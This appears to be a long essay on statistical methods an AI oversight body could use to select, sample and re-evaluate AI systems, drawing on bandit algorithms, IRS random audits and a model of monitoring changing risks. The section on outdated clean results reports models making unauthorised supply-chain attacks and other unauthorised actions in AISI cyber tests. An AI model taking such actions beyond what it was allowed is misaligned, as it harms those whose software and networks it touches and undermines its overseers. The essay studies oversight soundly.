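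predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)),

where *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is their average, and *V* measures how much they have varied among the applicants already in the data. A characteristic that rarely varied in past data earns a large bonus. Both algorithms updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

Li and colleagues estimate that 27% of the applicants picked by the UCB rule would have been hired, compared with 32% for the myopic algorithm and 10% for the company's recruiters. The UCB rule would also have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from about 9% to 24%, while the myopic algorithm would have cut it to 4%. Exploration would therefore have changed who was interviewed, but it would have led to about a sixth fewer hires than the myopic algorithm from the same number of interviews.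 The size of this loss is uncertain, because they found no statistically significant difference between the two algorithms when they followed the hiring rates over time.

The study does not show that the exploration produced enough learning to justify it. Neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the 16 months. The UCB rule learned faster only in a simulation in which Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of one group of applicants.

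The study was also not a live trial, so the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed, and Li and colleagues had to infer everyone else's outcomes from similar applicants. To support this inference, they compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Strict recruiters' picks did no better in interviews than lenient recruiters' picks, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting good applicants by signs missing from the data.

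An AI oversight body would probably gain more from exploration than this company did. The company started with the results of more than 2,600 interviews, and Li and colleagues note that exploration adds little when the initial data are rich and the pattern is stable. An oversight body has a few dozen results, and the industry it oversees is changing fast. But the bonus would need adjusting for AI, because it rewards unusual targets, and what evaluators learn from the most unusual AI system may not apply to any other.

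### Where the rules fail for AI oversight

In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) reviewed how public agencies might use bandits and related algorithms, for example to choose tax audits, workplace inspections and environmental checks. They saw promise but warned against the "advertisement fallacy", their term for assuming that methods developed for online advertising will work unchanged in government. An advertiser learns within seconds whether a user clicked, and can try again thousands of times a day.

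An oversight body makes very few choices. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the usual guarantee for UCB rules and Thompson sampling, which is that regret grows no faster than √(*KT* ln *T*), apart from a constant factor, where *K* is the number of groups and *T* is the number of choices. With three groups and 100 evaluations, this comes to about 37 violations. But the body in the example could lose at most 30 in those five years by never exploring, so the guarantee does not help it. Qin and Russo also warn that their theory is unsuitable when the population is small or experiments are expensive. With so few groups and evaluations, a direct calculation like the one for the four evaluations is more reliable than an algorithm designed for the long run, and staff can see which assumptions it depends on.

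Slow results reduce the value of exploring. If the body had the four results before it chose its other 16 targets, it could switch those 16 as well and would gain an expected 0.74 violations in the first year, more than the total it gives up by exploring. If the results arrive only after it has chosen the next year's targets, it has to wait another year for any gain. Henderson and colleagues describe this problem at Brazil's anti-corruption agency, which has to choose each year's audits of local governments without the latest results because audits can take years.

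Uneven delays can also mislead. If AI companies contest bad findings and accept good ones, the clean results will come in first, and a body that judged only by completed evaluations would think the new type safer than it is. It should count unfinished cases as unknown, and perhaps ask evaluators for a provisional judgement.

Rare catastrophic harms are harder to deal with, partly because the example counts every violation equally. A body can correct this by weighting each violation by the harm it could do. If a violation in the new type would do twice as much harm as one in a flagged system, the new type has the higher expected harm from the start (2 × 0.16 = 0.32), and it is the better choice for both enforcement and learning.

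Weighting doesn't help the body learn how common a very rare flaw is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a catastrophic flaw exists in 1% of systems, and an 80% chance that it exists in only 0.1%. If the body spent all 20 of a year's evaluations looking for the flaw and found nothing, the chance of the higher rate would fall only from 20% to 17%. That difference would change hardly any decisions. The body would learn more by looking for weaknesses that make a catastrophe possible and are common enough to measure, such as monitoring that an AI agent can switch off. Regret is also a poor standard here, because detections in later years do not make up for a catastrophe that happened while the body was exploring elsewhere.

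Finally, a body should explore where it is unsure of the violation rate, not where it is unsure of the next result. The outcome of a fair coin toss is uncertain, but another toss teaches nothing about a coin already known to be fair. In the example, results are hardest to predict for the flagged systems, because their rate of 30% is closer to even odds than 16% or 5%. A body that explored wherever it was least sure of the next result would therefore keep evaluating flagged systems, although it already knows their violation rate.

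Evaluators add noise of their own, as the gap between strict and lenient food inspectors in Chicago suggests. Missed violations also slow learning. If evaluators in the example detected only half of all violations, moving four evaluations to the new type would lose only 0.28 detected violations, but the gain would fall from 0.93 to 0.26 a year. Making up that loss would take just over a year instead of seven months.

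More evaluations may not help if each becomes less thorough. In the surveillance problem that Grant and colleagues study, a searcher who covers a longer stretch of border misses more of what happens there. Their UCB rule accounts for missed events, but the controller must know the detection probabilities or at least the form they take. An AI oversight body could estimate its own detection rate by planting known flaws in a test model and checking how many its evaluators find.

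Even a rule that handled all of this would be designed only to find violations, and would not by itself give the body an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

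## Catching violations and measuring their frequency with one sample

The simplest way to get such an estimate is to reserve some evaluations for a random sample and use the rest for enforcement. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does this on a scale that no AI oversight body could match.

### A separate random sample

The IRS's National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of individual tax returns. It sorts all returns into groups by income, type of business and credits claimed, then draws some at random from each group. Since the IRS knows how many returns each group contains, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. The auditors check nearly every line of a return, whereas ordinary IRS audits look at specific issues and go mainly to returns with high risk scores.

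The sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2015, and to about 4,000 in most years since 2017, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources. Its officials told GAO that the smaller sample makes the estimates less certain, especially for particular kinds of taxpayer. The sample used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit and now includes fewer than 500.

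The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. It also uses them to estimate how much it wrongly pays out in credits and to update the models that pick its ordinary audits. Sometimes the results point to a remedy other than auditing. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that people report their wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of the kinds of income that nobody else reports to the IRS. Requiring more payers to report what they pay could therefore close part of the gap without more audits.

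Two weaknesses of the programme would matter even more for AI. First, it is slow. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022 and based its projections for 2022 largely on the same audits. Evaluators would learn very little about current AI systems from those of eight years ago. Second, the sample measures only what auditors detect. To allow for what they miss, the IRS applies a statistical adjustment that nearly doubles its estimate of individual underreporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion. An AI oversight body would need a similar adjustment for the violations its evaluators miss.

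Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls these people "guinea pigs" who spend time and money to help the agency do its job better. It reports that witnesses at a 1995 congressional hearing made the same complaint about the programme's predecessor, and that compensation was among the proposals. Lederman (2020) told Congress that people whose audit finds nothing may also decide that they have been paying too much. The Tax Policy Center's *Improving the IRS National Research Program* gives the usual defence, that knowing where errors occur lets the IRS direct its resources to protect honest taxpayers.

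The complaint is probably weaker for AI companies, which can bear an evaluation more easily than most individuals can. But a three-month evaluation could be a serious burden for a small developer, and an oversight body that selects companies at random might reasonably pay some of their expenses.

### What a small sample can show

In the running example, four clean evaluations of the new type reduced the chance that it was bad from 20% to 0.8%. This relied on the body's assumption that the type's violation rate was either 60% or 5%, and without that assumption, four clean results are weak evidence.

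If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no violations in *n* random evaluations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At the 95% confidence level, a clean record rules out only the rates for which this chance is below 5%. Four clean results leave open any rate up to about 53%, and 20 leave open any rate up to about 14%. These limits are slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the group. To show that a rate is below 5%, the body would need 59 clean results, which would take almost three years.

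Precise estimates take longer still. In 2018 the US budget office asked federal agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 10% of the 200 systems were in violation, a body would have to evaluate about 130 of them to reach this precision, which would take more than six years.

A body that only wants to know whether a problem is widespread needs fewer evaluations. If the failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random evaluations find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this formula to a new kind of audit inside AI companies. AI writes most of the new code at the leading developers, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff are approving work they do not understand. In a comprehension audit, an independent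 auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, and questions the people responsible for it, who may not use AI to answer. If they cannot explain the work, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until they can.

If staff would fail 25% of such audits, 17 random audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, the auditors would need 90 for the same chance. These figures depend on drawing the cases independently. If the auditors saved time by taking all 17 from three or four teams, their chance of finding a failure would be lower, because colleagues are likely to pass or fail together.

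Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring the failure rate. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with any rate from below 1% to about 29%. Bodkin and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to look more closely, which seems right for such a small sample. They would let auditors choose many cases by warning signs, such as a lack of human review, but recommend choosing a portion at random so that trends are visible.

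One rule of theirs worth copying is that auditors may drop a case they chose themselves if the preparation reassures them, but must complete every case drawn at random. If they could also drop random cases, they would tend to drop the good ones, and the remaining sample would make the company look worse than it is.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The body can use the same random sample to catch violations and to estimate how common they are. It can make risky systems more likely to be selected, as long as every system has some chance of selection and the body records that chance. The body can then correct the estimate for the unequal chances using a method that the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952.

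Let *y* be 1 if a system is in violation and 0 if it is not, and let *p* be its selection probability. The estimate of the total number of violations is the sum of *y*/*p* over the systems that the body evaluates. To see why this works, consider one system. With probability *p* the body evaluates it and adds *y*/*p* to the estimate; otherwise it adds nothing. On average the system therefore contributes

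*p* × (*y*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *y*,

which is exactly what it should. Adding up all the systems, the estimate equals the true number of violations on average. This holds however bad the risk scores are, because the calculation uses only the probabilities. Bad scores make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

Suppose the body in the running example gives each of the 40 flagged systems a selection probability of 0.4 and each of the other 160 a probability of 0.025. On average, it evaluates 16 flagged systems and four others. To estimate the total number of violations, it counts each one found in the flagged group as 1/0.4 = 2.5 violations and each one found elsewhere as 1/0.025 = 40. If it finds five violations among the flagged systems and one among the others, its estimate is 12.5 + 40 = 52.5. If it had found none among the others, the estimate would be 12.5.

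A single result therefore moves the estimated prevalence from 6% to 26%. If the new type is no worse than ordinary systems, the true number is 20. In about four years out of five, the four evaluations outside the flagged group would find nothing, and the estimate would be around 12. In most other years they would find one violation, and the estimate would be around 52. Over many years the estimates would average about 20, but almost none of them would be close to 20.

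The body can reduce the noise by moving evaluations out of the flagged group. The table assumes that 20 systems are in violation and that the body fixes in advance how many evaluations each group gets.

| Flagged systems evaluated | Other systems evaluated | Average number of violations found | Typical error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.0 | No estimate possible |
| 16 | 4 | 5.0 | 18 |
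| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 7 | 13 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 20 drawn from all 200 at random | | 2.0 | 13 |

The simple random draw in the last row catches fewer violations and measures their frequency less accurately than dividing the evaluations evenly between the two groups. A body that wants statistics therefore has no reason to ignore its risk scores. Moving the first few evaluations outside the flagged group means catching one fewer violation a year, but it gives the body an unbiased, if imprecise, estimate where it had none. If conditions stayed the same and the body averaged five years of results, the typical error would fall from 18 systems to about 8.

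The division into seven and 13 gives the smallest error. It follows Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 under which a group's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. But the body has to know the standard deviations before it has the results. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, examine whether it is worth learning them during sampling. In their simplest design, the experimenter first samples every group equally, then shifts the remaining effort to the groups where results vary most. They prove that this can beat equal sampling even at modest sample sizes, if the groups differ enough and the first stage is informative.

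Neither condition suits a small oversight body. When each result is either a violation or none, the standard deviation at a violation rate of *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is 0.46 at 30% and 0.22 at 5%. If the body wanted to know the rates in its three groups equally well, having exact values for these standard deviations would reduce the total squared error by only 9–13% compared with equal sampling. A first stage of a few evaluations could also easily mislead it, since four results without a violation would give an estimated standard deviation of zero. The body would do better to decide in advance how to divide its evaluations, using its best guesses.

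Lin and colleagues also consider an experimenter who wants both accurate estimates and good results during the experiment. They propose rules that mix a bandit algorithm with sampling for accuracy, and prove that the combined loss shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/3), where *N* is the number of trials. At that rate, halving the loss takes eight times as many trials. That would be a major obstacle for a body that does 20 evaluations a year, but not for Netflix, which they say ran an adaptive experiment on about 125,000 visitors.

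### Adaptive Bin Sampling

Tax agencies have enough data to let a model set the selection probabilities. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on a method for this, Adaptive Bin Sampling, which they describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The running example is far smaller than the uses they had in mind, but it is large enough to show the steps.

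The body first trains a model on past results and uses it to give every system a risk score. It automatically evaluates the systems with the highest scores, say 12 of the flagged ones. It then converts the remaining scores into sampling weights with a formula such as e^(α × score), where the body chooses α. A large α exaggerates the differences between scores and concentrates the sample on risky systems, while an α close to zero makes all systems almost equally likely to be drawn. For simplicity, suppose the body uses the scores themselves as weights: 0.30 for the 28 remaining flagged systems, 0.16 for the 40 of the new type and 0.05 for the 120 ordinary ones.

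Next, the body sorts these 188 systems into bins with similar scores, which in this case are the three groups. A bin's chance in each draw is its average score divided by the sum of the bins' average scores, so the flagged bin has a chance of 0.30/0.51, or 59%. The new type has 31% and the ordinary bin 10%. For each of the eight evaluations it has left, the body draws a bin and then picks a system from that bin at random, skipping any it has already picked. A system's selection probability is

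number of draws × chance of its bin / number of systems in its bin,

which is 8 × 0.31/40, or about 0.06, for the new type.

After the evaluations, the body counts each violation among the first 12 systems once, because it was certain to evaluate them. It counts each violation among the other systems as 1 divided by that system's probability of selection. It then adds all the results to its records and retrains the model for the next year. If an incident forces the body to evaluate a particular system, it could treat that system like the first 12, counting any violation once, and apply the draw to the rest.

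The new type would receive an average of 2.5 evaluations a year, although nobody had decided to explore it. The method is weaker for the ordinary bin, where the selection probability is so low that finding one violation would add 153 to the estimate, more than the number of ordinary systems. To limit this, Henderson and colleagues let the user set a minimum selection probability for every bin. With a minimum of 25%, finding one violation among the ordinary systems would add 60.

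### A test on American tax returns

Henderson and colleagues used the National Research Program to compare ways of choosing audits. The IRS had audited everyone in the program's random sample, so the researchers avoided the selective labels problem by treating that sample as if it were the whole country.

Henderson and colleagues used the samples for 2006 to 2014. In each year an algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 entries from each return. It received the results after a year's delay, so it audited at random for the first two years and chose returns for 2008 using only the 2006 audits. After each year's results came in, it also had to estimate the average underreporting in the whole population. They ran every method 20 times, each on a different random 80% of the data.

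| How the 600 audits were chosen | Underreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical error in a single year | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts (greedy) | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random; estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits; estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
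| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring the estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

The average error measures how far a method's estimates lean in one direction, since random errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical error (the root mean square) also includes those random errors.

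Adding a random element cost very little revenue. All the methods except purely random selection found similar amounts of tax, and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the greedy method's lead of about 5% may be due to chance. Purely random selection found less than a third as much and led to audits of many more people who owed little or nothing.

Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates were less accurate than its average error suggests. In a typical year, its estimate was further from the truth than the greedy method's. The most accurate method in a single year combined mostly greedy selection with 10% random audits and used a model to fill in the rest. It was more accurate than even the fully random sample, probably because the model could reuse information from earlier years.

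Henderson and colleagues nevertheless call estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public purposes. One practical reason to agree is that they could calculate the model's error only because they knew the right answer, whereas an agency using the model would not know whether its estimate was 6% or 16% out. Bias also persists when the agency averages several years of estimates, while random error shrinks. Averaged over four years, the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling would have a typical error of about 13%, compared with at least 16% for greedy selection, but it would still take many years to become more accurate than the mixed method with the model.

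An AI oversight body could not use the most accurate method, even if it accepted the bias, because it would have too little data. The model was trained on 600 audits a year, each with the same 500 entries, and 20 evaluations of very different AI systems would not be enough to build anything similar. The body would have to either weight results by selection probability, which produces large errors, or report a range that openly depends on experts' guesses.

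The IRS has traditionally trained its main risk model only on random audits and ignored the results of its far more numerous targeted ones. The experiment also suggests that this wastes information, because training a model only on the random audits reduced the tax found by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. An AI oversight body has so few results that it should use all of them to train its staff and risk scores, while recording which came from a random draw.

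### Why greedy selection did so well

Surprisingly, the method that found the most tax did no deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues think it explored by accident. Tax returns vary enormously, the mix of returns changed from year to year, and the model made many mistakes, so the 600 returns with the highest predictions always included many that a random draw might have picked. The two years of random audits at the start must have helped too.

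Little of this applies to AI. The body in the running example starts without any random results and never evaluates the new type by mistake. A model can learn about one taxpayer from another because all tax returns have the same entries, but a new type of AI system may have features that no evaluated system shares. The rapid replacement of AI models might provide some accidental variety, but a body would be unwise to count on it. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may not explore enough with a larger population and budget.

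Evidence from other settings is another reason not to rely on it. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the exercise on census data, where the task was to find people with high incomes, a rule with an exploration bonus performed better. They attribute this to the census data being more stable than the tax data. On the tax returns, the bonus sent more audits to people with very high incomes without finding more tax, probably because their returns were hard to predict however many the model was trained on.

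Chugg and Ho (2021), in *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits*, found that greedy selection can do worse than choosing at random. They had helped design a door-to-door Covid-19 testing programme and simulated how such a programme should divide its tests among areas as an epidemic spreads. Greedy allocation often missed outbreaks in new areas. Several bandit algorithms did better, and Chugg and Ho could still estimate prevalence accurately by combining these algorithms with sampling theory. A new type of AI system with a high violation rate is more like an outbreak in an untested area than an unusual tax return.

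### Combined samples in practice

The IRS has since changed its random sample along similar lines. For tax year 2019, it audited 4,000 returns chosen in the traditional way and 4,000 chosen with the help of machine learning, then dropped the traditional method. According to GAO, the new sample has two parts. For the first, of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from an audit about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then draws at random within each group, so that every return has a chance of being selected. The second part is 2,500 returns whose filers are likely to owe a lot more tax.

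It is not yet clear how well this works. The IRS adopted the method for all its research audits before evaluating it, and as of August 2025, according to GAO, it had written an evaluation plan but not finished it. GAO also warned that results vary so much by chance that the IRS could need years to find out whether the new sample meets its aims. An oversight body with 20 evaluations a year would need far longer to test its own method, so it will have to choose one based largely on theory and other agencies' experience.

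IRS researchers are also trying to make up for the smaller sample with ordinary audits. Roy, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias*, explored ways of adding these audits to the random ones and correcting for how the IRS chose them. An AI oversight body could make this correction much more easily if it recorded each system's probability of selection from the beginning, because evaluators couldn't reconstruct those probabilities years later from their memory of why they chose a system.

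Greece has used a combined system to make live decisions. In the summer of 2020 it reopened its borders to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for Covid-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, giving their age, sex and where they were coming from. Eva grouped them into types and estimated from recent tests how common infection was in each. It assigned most tests to the types with high estimates, but also tested types for which it had little recent data. Results took a day or two, so it allowed for tests still awaiting results. The government used the estimates to decide which countries' travellers should face stricter rules.

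Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published case numbers, deaths or test results. These comparisons come from modelling because Greece did not run a trial, but the tests and decisions were real. The advantage over random testing was greatest at the height of the season, when tests were scarcest, which is encouraging for a body that can evaluate only a tenth of its targets.

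The published figures were poor predictors of infection among arriving travellers, much as developers' disclosures can be a poor guide to their risk. But Greece could run thousands of tests a day and correct a wrong estimate within days, which no AI oversight body can do.

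## How often to re-evaluate when risks change

Greece had to keep testing travellers from countries that looked safe, because an outbreak could start there at any time. An oversight body is in a similar position with AI systems that have passed an evaluation. In the running example, four clean evaluations of the new type reduced the chance that it was bad from 20% to 0.8%, assuming the type would not change. If the type instead had a 10% chance of turning bad each year, the chance that it was bad would return to about 20% after two years without another evaluation.

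### How a clean result goes out of date

A clean result describes one version of a system, with the tools and computing power it had during the test. Developers then update the model, connect it to new tools or sell it for new uses. Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly such changes can matter. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The ability to break in is not itself a violation, but it affects which safeguards a model needs, so a model that fails to break in has the equivalent of a clean result.

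In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower, another range that simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, only weeks later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

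AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. But by December, two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports totals of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities, not what the public can do with them.

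A company's older model can therefore be a poor guide to its next one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on different tests, where the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Behaviour can also get worse from one model to the next. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

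A result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing power, so a user with a larger budget might get further than the evaluators did. New tools also create new opportunities for harm. OpenAI describes an AISI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. The model took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. A clean result from a test without internet access could not have ruled out such actions.

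### A risk that switches on and off

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how closely a regulator should watch a changing risk. An earlier version, *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), applied the model to policing.

At any moment the target is in either a high-risk or a low-risk state, and the regulator can't see which. In the high-risk state, opportunities to break the rules arise λ times a year and someone takes a share *x* of them, so there are λ*x* violations a year. In the low-risk state there are none. The state switches from low to high at rate ρ_L and from high to low at rate ρ_H. One of the paper's examples is a newly discovered software flaw, which is dangerous until somebody fixes it.

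The regulator chooses a monitoring intensity *y* between 0 and 1, which is the share of violations it catches and stops. A year of full monitoring costs *c* times as much as the harm from one undetected violation. The paper first assumes that monitoring does not affect how often violations occur, but later drops this assumption to study deterrence.

Let *p* be the regulator's belief, the probability it assigns to the high-risk state. As long as it detects nothing, its belief changes at the rate

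d*p*/d*t* = ρ_L(1 − *p*) − ρ_H*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)λ*xy*.

The term ρ_L(1 − *p*) raises the belief because a low-risk target may have become dangerous since the last check. The term ρ_H*p* lowers it because a high-risk target may have become safe. Both apply even without monitoring. The last term lowers the belief when monitoring finds nothing, and does so faster when monitoring is more intense or a high-risk target would commit more violations. This term is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because a regulator that is already certain learns nothing from a clean result. A detection proves that the state is high-risk, so the belief jumps to 1.

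Suppose the target becomes high-risk at a rate of 0.2 a year and low-risk at a rate of 0.3. It commits two violations a year in the high-risk state, and a year of full monitoring costs 0.6. Without monitoring, the belief settles where the first two terms cancel out, at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.40. Under full monitoring with no detections, it falls towards 0.086, so even a very long clean record leaves nearly a 9% chance that the target is high-risk now.

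### Why following the data may not help

Che and colleagues compare three policies. A static policy ignores past results and always uses the long-run average. In the example, the average is 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 violations a year, which is more than the monitoring cost of 0.6, so the regulator monitors fully all the time. It misses no violations and loses 0.6 a year.

A myopic policy updates the belief *p* after every result and monitors whenever the expected value of the violations stopped exceeds the cost of monitoring. This happens when 2*p* is greater than 0.6, so the myopic cutoff is a belief of 0.30. An optimal policy also includes the value of what the regulator would learn from monitoring.

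The myopic policy looks better than the static one, since it can save money when the risk seems low. But in the long run both lose exactly the same amount. To see why, note that the regulator's expected loss per year at belief *p* is

2*p*(1 − *y*) + 0.6*y*,

which is the harm from the violations it misses plus the cost of monitoring.

When the belief is above 0.30, the myopic regulator monitors fully. Setting *y* to 1 gives a loss of 0.6.

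If it keeps finding nothing, its belief falls to 0.30 and stays there. It can't go lower, because below 0.30 the regulator would stop monitoring, and without monitoring the belief would rise again towards 0.40. The intensity that holds it at 0.30 is the one that makes the belief equation equal zero:

*y* = (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.05/0.42, or about 12%.

At that belief the loss is 0.6(1 − *y*) + 0.6*y* = 0.6 for any *y*. The myopic regulator therefore loses 0.6 a year at every belief it can hold in the long run, the same as if it had ignored the data. Data could reduce this loss only by taking the regulator's belief below 0.30, where not monitoring gives a strictly lower loss than monitoring, but the regulator stops collecting data before its belief falls that far.

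The two policies also tie when the myopic cutoff is above the long-run belief of 0.40, because both regulators eventually stop monitoring, and when it is below the minimum of 0.086, because both always monitor fully.

This does not contradict the gains from targeting in Gujarat or at OSHA. Those gains came from telling different plants and workplaces apart, whereas the model has a single risk and the regulator uses data only to follow its changes. The static regulator also has the advantage of knowing the true long-run average, which a new AI oversight body would need data to estimate.

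### Why the best policy keeps some monitoring going

The optimal policy in this example has a cutoff below 0.30. At a belief of 0.20, a year of full monitoring would stop only 0.4 violations on average, so the immediate benefit alone doesn't justify it. But if the monitoring detected a violation, the regulator would know the target was high-risk and could monitor it fully while the danger was likely to last. High-risk periods in the example last more than three years on average.

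At its cutoff, the regulator neither monitors fully nor stops. Full monitoring with no detections would push the belief below the cutoff, where more monitoring isn't worth its cost. Stopping would let the belief rise back above the cutoff, where monitoring is worthwhile again. The regulator therefore monitors just enough to hold the belief steady until it detects something. At a cutoff of 0.20, this takes an intensity of

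(0.2 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10/0.32, or about 31%.

Che and colleagues explain that in practice this means alternating between full monitoring and none. Evaluators would spend nearly four months a year on the target, compared with about six weeks at the myopic cutoff. The table shows long-run averages, including the periods of full monitoring after a detection.

| Policy | Average monitoring intensity | Cost of monitoring per year | Violations missed per year | Total loss per year |
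|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static (always monitor) | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Myopic (cutoff 0.30) | 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Lower cutoff (0.20) | 57% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The cutoff of 0.20 is illustrative and not exactly optimal, but a cutoff of 0.15 gives almost the same total. The static regulator monitors too much, while the myopic one monitors too little. The lower cutoff reduces the loss by about 14%, a useful but modest gain.

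If violations are rare enough even in the high-risk state, the optimal policy is also to stop monitoring eventually, because detecting a high-risk period would not save enough to justify the search.

The belief equation also gives a rough estimate of how long an oversight body can wait before re-evaluating a system. Suppose a thorough evaluation leaves it with a belief of 0.10. Without another evaluation, the belief after *t* years is 0.40 − 0.30e^(−0.5*t*). It reaches the lower cutoff of 0.20 after about ten months and the myopic cutoff of 0.30 after 2.2 years. If the target switched between states twice as fast in both directions, these times would halve. They are only a guide, since the cutoffs come from a model in which the regulator can adjust its monitoring at any moment.

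### What whistleblowers and incident reports add

The tie between the static and myopic policies depends on the regulator learning only from its own monitoring. The regulator may also learn when employees, users or other companies report violations, which Che and colleagues call passive learning. They assume that each report comes too late to prevent the harm but still proves that the target is high-risk.

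Reports help a myopic regulator because they keep arriving after it stops monitoring. If reports would reveal enough violations, their absence is evidence of safety, and the belief can fall below 0.30 without any monitoring. In the example, this happens once reports reveal more than about 12% of the violations that monitoring misses. This threshold equals the monitoring intensity at the myopic cutoff, because reports then provide as much information as monitoring did. With fewer reports, the regulator reduces its own monitoring to match and still loses 0.6 a year. If reports reveal 30% of missed violations, the myopic policy's loss falls to about 0.49 a year. The static regulator gains nothing because it ignores reports too.

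This is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers, but the regulator has to know what share of violations they would report. Suppose it assumes 30% when they would report none. It would treat the lack of reports as good news, let its belief fall to about 0.20 and stop monitoring. It would then miss every violation, an average of 0.8 a year, which is worse than if it had ignored the data.

An AI oversight body could use its own evaluations to check its assumption about what share of violations outsiders report. If evaluators found ten violations and outsiders had already reported three of them, 30% would be a reasonable first estimate. The body should make a separate estimate for each kind of violation, since outsiders can see some kinds much better than others.

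### Many changing targets

An oversight body has to divide its evaluations among many targets, all of which may be changing. The Gittins index gives an exact solution only to bandit problems in which an option stays the same while nobody chooses it. In the late 1980s the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped this restriction, which gave what is known as a restless bandit problem.

According to Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, restless bandit problems are in general intractable, meaning that no practical method is likely to solve all of them exactly. The number of possible situations grows too fast as systems are added. If the body in the running example could hold any of ten beliefs about each of its 200 systems, it would have to plan for 10^200 combinations.

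Whittle's shortcut was to require the body to do 20 evaluations a year on average, rather than exactly 20 every year. The body can then put a price on an evaluation and decide separately whether each system is worth evaluating at that price. A system's Whittle index is the price at which the body would be indifferent between evaluating it and leaving it alone. The body calculates the index for every system and evaluates the 20 with the highest values. As *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) points out, this replaces one enormous problem with a separate calculation for each target.

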